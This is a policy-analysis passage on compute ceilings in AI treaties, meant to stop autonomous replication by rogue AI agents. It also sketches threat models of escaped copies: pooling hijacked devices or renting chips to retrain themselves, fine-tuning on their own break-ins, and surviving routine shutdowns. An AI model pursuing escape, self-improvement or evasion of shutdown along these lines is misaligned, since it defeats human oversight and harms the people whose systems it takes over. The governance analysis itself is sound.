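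The pass mark matters as much as the margins. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in only 13 per cent of attempts, but that rate gives it a 75 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If governments fear even a single escape, this model passes too. It probably took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the same margins give a ceiling between 1.4 × 10^22 and 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

If testers use the best available scaffolding, weaker models will pass, which lowers C_pass. The testers can then use a smaller e, because the test already includes part of the gain from scaffolding. Testing this way may therefore leave the ceiling about where it was, but it replaces some guesswork with measurement.

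Ceilings this low would be hard to enforce. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about 24 days to reach 3.3 × 10^22. To restore the two-year delay, governments would have to register any hardware more powerful than half an H100.

### The same sum for a higher rung

No model is known to have passed rungs 3 and 4, where an agent earns enough to cover its costs and survives opposition. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) describes full escape as still hypothetical but "perhaps nearby". There is no C_pass to start from, so a negotiator has to assume one. The last two rows of the table show two possible assumptions.

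| What the ceiling should prevent | C_pass (FLOP) | Ceiling if methods stand still | Ceiling at threefold progress for two years | Ceiling at sixfold progress for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 2, one success in ten attempts | 6.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^21 |
| Rung 2, one success in three attempts | 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | **1.3 × 10^23** | **3.3 × 10^22** |
| Full ARA, first assumption | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
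| Full ARA, second assumption | 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |

The right ceiling depends on how much training compute full ARA takes, which nobody yet knows. If it first appears at 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the two treaty drafts would be about right. If it takes 10^27, governments could safely allow several times more compute than the drafts do, perhaps 20 times more. If 10^25 is enough, the drafts' ceiling is too high by a factor of 4 to 18.

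### What a research freeze would change

Stopping research into better methods would raise the ceiling considerably. With g at 1, no margin for progress is needed, and the ceiling for the second row rises to 1.2 × 10^24, close to the figure MIRI reached by other reasoning. But the freeze would have to be nearly complete to last. If secret or accidental discoveries improved efficiency by only 20 per cent a year, the improvement over 20 years would be 38-fold, slightly more than two years of progress at sixfold a year.

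A ceiling on training runs would not by itself freeze AI progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each one's original paper. The experiments that introduced the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and nine of the improvements needed almost no compute. If governments had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s, about half of the improvements would still have been possible.

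The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models, so the compute actually used was higher. But researchers would have run smaller experiments if they had been short of compute, so the estimate overstates what they needed.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds to the evidence that a ceiling would slow progress. It attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute in larger runs, and the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from larger budgets. This is compatible with Barnett's result, since researchers with small budgets might still find plenty of ideas, but with each saving less compute.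 A negotiator could then justify a g below 3, though neither paper covers improvements in post-training.

Governments could also limit the total compute that each developer spends on research, instead of only the size of each run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

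If labour stays the same and compute falls to a tenth, progress slows to about 35 per cent of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain becomes 1.9-fold, and the two-year margin shrinks from 36 to about 3.6. The formula is only one plausible way to describe research, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that researchers can do more with little compute than the formula implies. Still, limiting research compute might shrink the margin nearly as much as banning research topics would, and inspectors could verify the limit by monitoring chips instead of interviewing scientists.

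### Published models that already pass

One objection is that a ceiling based on rung 2 comes too late. Anyone can download the Qwen models that passed, so banning new models with the same ability would not keep that ability from people who want to misuse it.

A limit may come too late even for some unpublished models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies of a model over many chips and saves intermediate versions, so a government that had deleted everything could not prove it to a rival. Inspectors would then have to look for anyone with the few chips needed to run the model, whereas training it may have taken 10,000 to 100,000.

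The objection is a good reason not to base the ceiling on rung 2. It is weaker against a ceiling meant to prevent full ARA, because the published models still seem to lack much of what full ARA requires. The Toronto worm, which ran on a published model, did not have to cover its own costs or hide, yet it completed the whole attack in only about 37 per cent of attempts, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

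Published models limit what a low ceiling can achieve at first. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A new model trained with 10^23 FLOP would be weaker, so a rogue agent would have no reason to switch to it. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, new models at 10^23 FLOP would catch up with DeepSeek-R1 after about two years. Lowering the ceiling to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would delay that by only seven months. For governments worried about rogue agents, the main benefit of a ceiling is that models much stronger than the published ones never become available.

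A ceiling on training compute matters because the easiest way for a rogue agent to improve is to download a better model. It can keep its scaffolding, notes and accounts and switch to new weights that someone else has trained. An agent that cannot pass an identity check this year may therefore be able to pass one next year using a newly published model. A ceiling would restrict it to the models already in circulation while banks and device makers strengthen their defences.

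The objection still holds if better scaffolding alone could make the strongest published models capable of ARA.

### Whether rogue copies could improve themselves

Rogue agents would ignore a treaty, so only the compute they could get would limit their own training. Two million hijacked household devices have roughly the computing power of 40 H100s. If those devices worked together as efficiently as chips in a data centre, they could perform 10^22 FLOP in about three days, 10^23 in a month and 10^24 in ten months. But they would be far slower, because each device has little memory and a slow connection to the others.

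Renting chips would be more practical. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000. A hundred copies that each saved a dollar a day could pay for it in about 100 days.

A run of that size is more than enough for fine-tuning. Agents could train themselves on records of their own successes at breaking into systems, applying for jobs, writing to clients or repairing failed installations. Small amounts of fine-tuning have already produced large gains on cybersecurity tasks. Long-term skills such as staying hidden would be harder to train.

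Building a stronger successor from scratch would be harder. The improvements in Barnett's catalogue concern pre-training, so agents that discovered one would have to train a new model to benefit from it. Progress would also be slow. If the agents had a ten-thousandth of a leading company's research compute but matched its skilled labour, which is improbable, they would advance at 1.6 per cent of the company's speed by the formula Tadepalli uses. A ten-thousandth of the speed is more realistic, because the agents' labour also runs on chips and would be just as limited.

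Existing models that escaped could therefore get better at particular tasks, but would be unlikely to start runaway self-improvement on stolen devices. The greater risk is that people help them by publishing stronger weights or giving them access to a large cluster. A ceiling on training compute addresses the publication of stronger weights, and a register of chips addresses access to large clusters.

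### Fixed, falling or tied to tests

Treaty drafters can choose among three designs, or combine them.

| Design | What changes the number | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | A new decision by governments | Everyone can plan for it and inspectors can check it | It allows stronger models as methods improve |
| Ceiling that falls on a schedule | The calendar | It tightens without a vote | Negotiators must guess the rate of progress years ahead |
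| Ceiling tied to tests | Results from the best capped models | It responds to what models can do | A dangerous model may exist before anyone acts |

A fixed compute ceiling suits a treaty with a strong research freeze. Without such a freeze, if training became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the ceiling after five years would match one that took 243 times as much compute when the treaty began.

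A schedule that lowered the ceiling by a fixed factor each year would cancel this out if drafters guessed the rate of progress correctly. If they assume threefold progress a year and the true rate is sixfold, the ceiling will be 32 times too high after five years. If they assume sixfold and the true rate is threefold, it will be 32 times too low and will forbid many harmless models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The faster growth began in April 2024, so a schedule written in 2023 would probably have been too lenient.

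Progress may be speeding up again. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The analysis behind that report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. Negotiators setting a schedule would need the same kind of evidence and would meet the same resistance to sharing it.

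Every reduction in the ceiling also makes it harder to enforce. A ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unregistered H100s could do that much computation in a week.

Tests would let governments respond to actual progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets test results inform changes to the thresholds but doesn't specify which result should lead to which change. A treaty linked to ARA could do so in advance. For example, the technical body could test the best capped models every six months and recalculate the ceiling whenever one of them passed a warning test.

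Frequent tests would also allow a higher ceiling. If progress is sixfold a year, the margin needed for two years is 36, but for six months it is only about 2.4, so the ceiling could be about 15 times higher. The interval has to include the time to run the tests, agree on a new number and enforce it. If that took another six months, the margin would be 6.

The warning test must be easier than full ARA, or the first alarm would come from a model that could already survive on its own. One possible warning sign is a model earning enough to cover its running costs for a month when testers provide a bank account and installation tools. To test survival, testers could build on *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which describes a test where an automated process regularly shuts down some of an agent's services to free up resources. This process follows a routine and does not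 search for hidden copies, so surviving it is much easier than evading a determined opponent. Passing the test would therefore not prove ARA, but it would be a reasonable warning.

Inspectors could also watch for better training methods directly. Kaplan calls pre-training loss an excellent research tool, although companies rarely publish it. If a treaty body measured it on the same secret set of texts each year, a sudden drop in loss at the same training compute would show that someone had found a more efficient method. The body could then lower the ceiling before a new model passed any test. Like any measure based on loss, this would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

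The most defensible approach seems to be to lower the ceiling on a modest schedule by default and let test results speed up or suspend the reductions. If governments failed to agree, the ceiling would still fall instead of becoming outdated. The main danger is that testers miss a capability and suspend a reduction that was needed, so a suspension should require stronger evidence than an extra cut. Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human gives a similarly asymmetric example, in which an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms but would raise it only if this were safe, to a standard such as provable guarantees.

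### Acting on a surprise result

Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that it can earn enough to cover its running costs. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the body's Director-General emergency powers, which could be used to immediately lower the ceiling and tighten the limits on chip clusters and research. If scaffolding gives a fivefold gain and a year of progress gives a sixfold gain, the new ceiling would be about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

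The United States and China would both have to approve these changes within thirty days, and either could also veto a pause in similar training runs. The same two governments appoint, and can recall, the Director-General, who serves a four-year term. If companies in one of these countries had just trained the surprising model, that country would lose the most from a lower ceiling and could block it.

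Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an emergency reduction stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it. A deadlock would then no longer end it, but a faulty test could halt useful work for years if one country refused to lift the reduction. As a compromise, negotiators could extend the first period to 90 days and have a second team repeat the test in that time. If the second team got the same result, the reduction would stay until new evidence justified lifting it.

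A lower ceiling would not affect the model that caused the alarm. Its developer would have to keep the weights secret, and the technical body would have to test other models trained with similar compute and methods, including published ones. Barnett also proposes that inspectors monitor how the developer uses its chips and watch for attempts to copy the weights, but warns that even this may be too late if somebody has already copied them. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring developers to train any model near the ceiling in a secure facility and withhold its weights until testing is finished. The rule would have to apply from the start, since nobody knows in advance which model will cause alarm.
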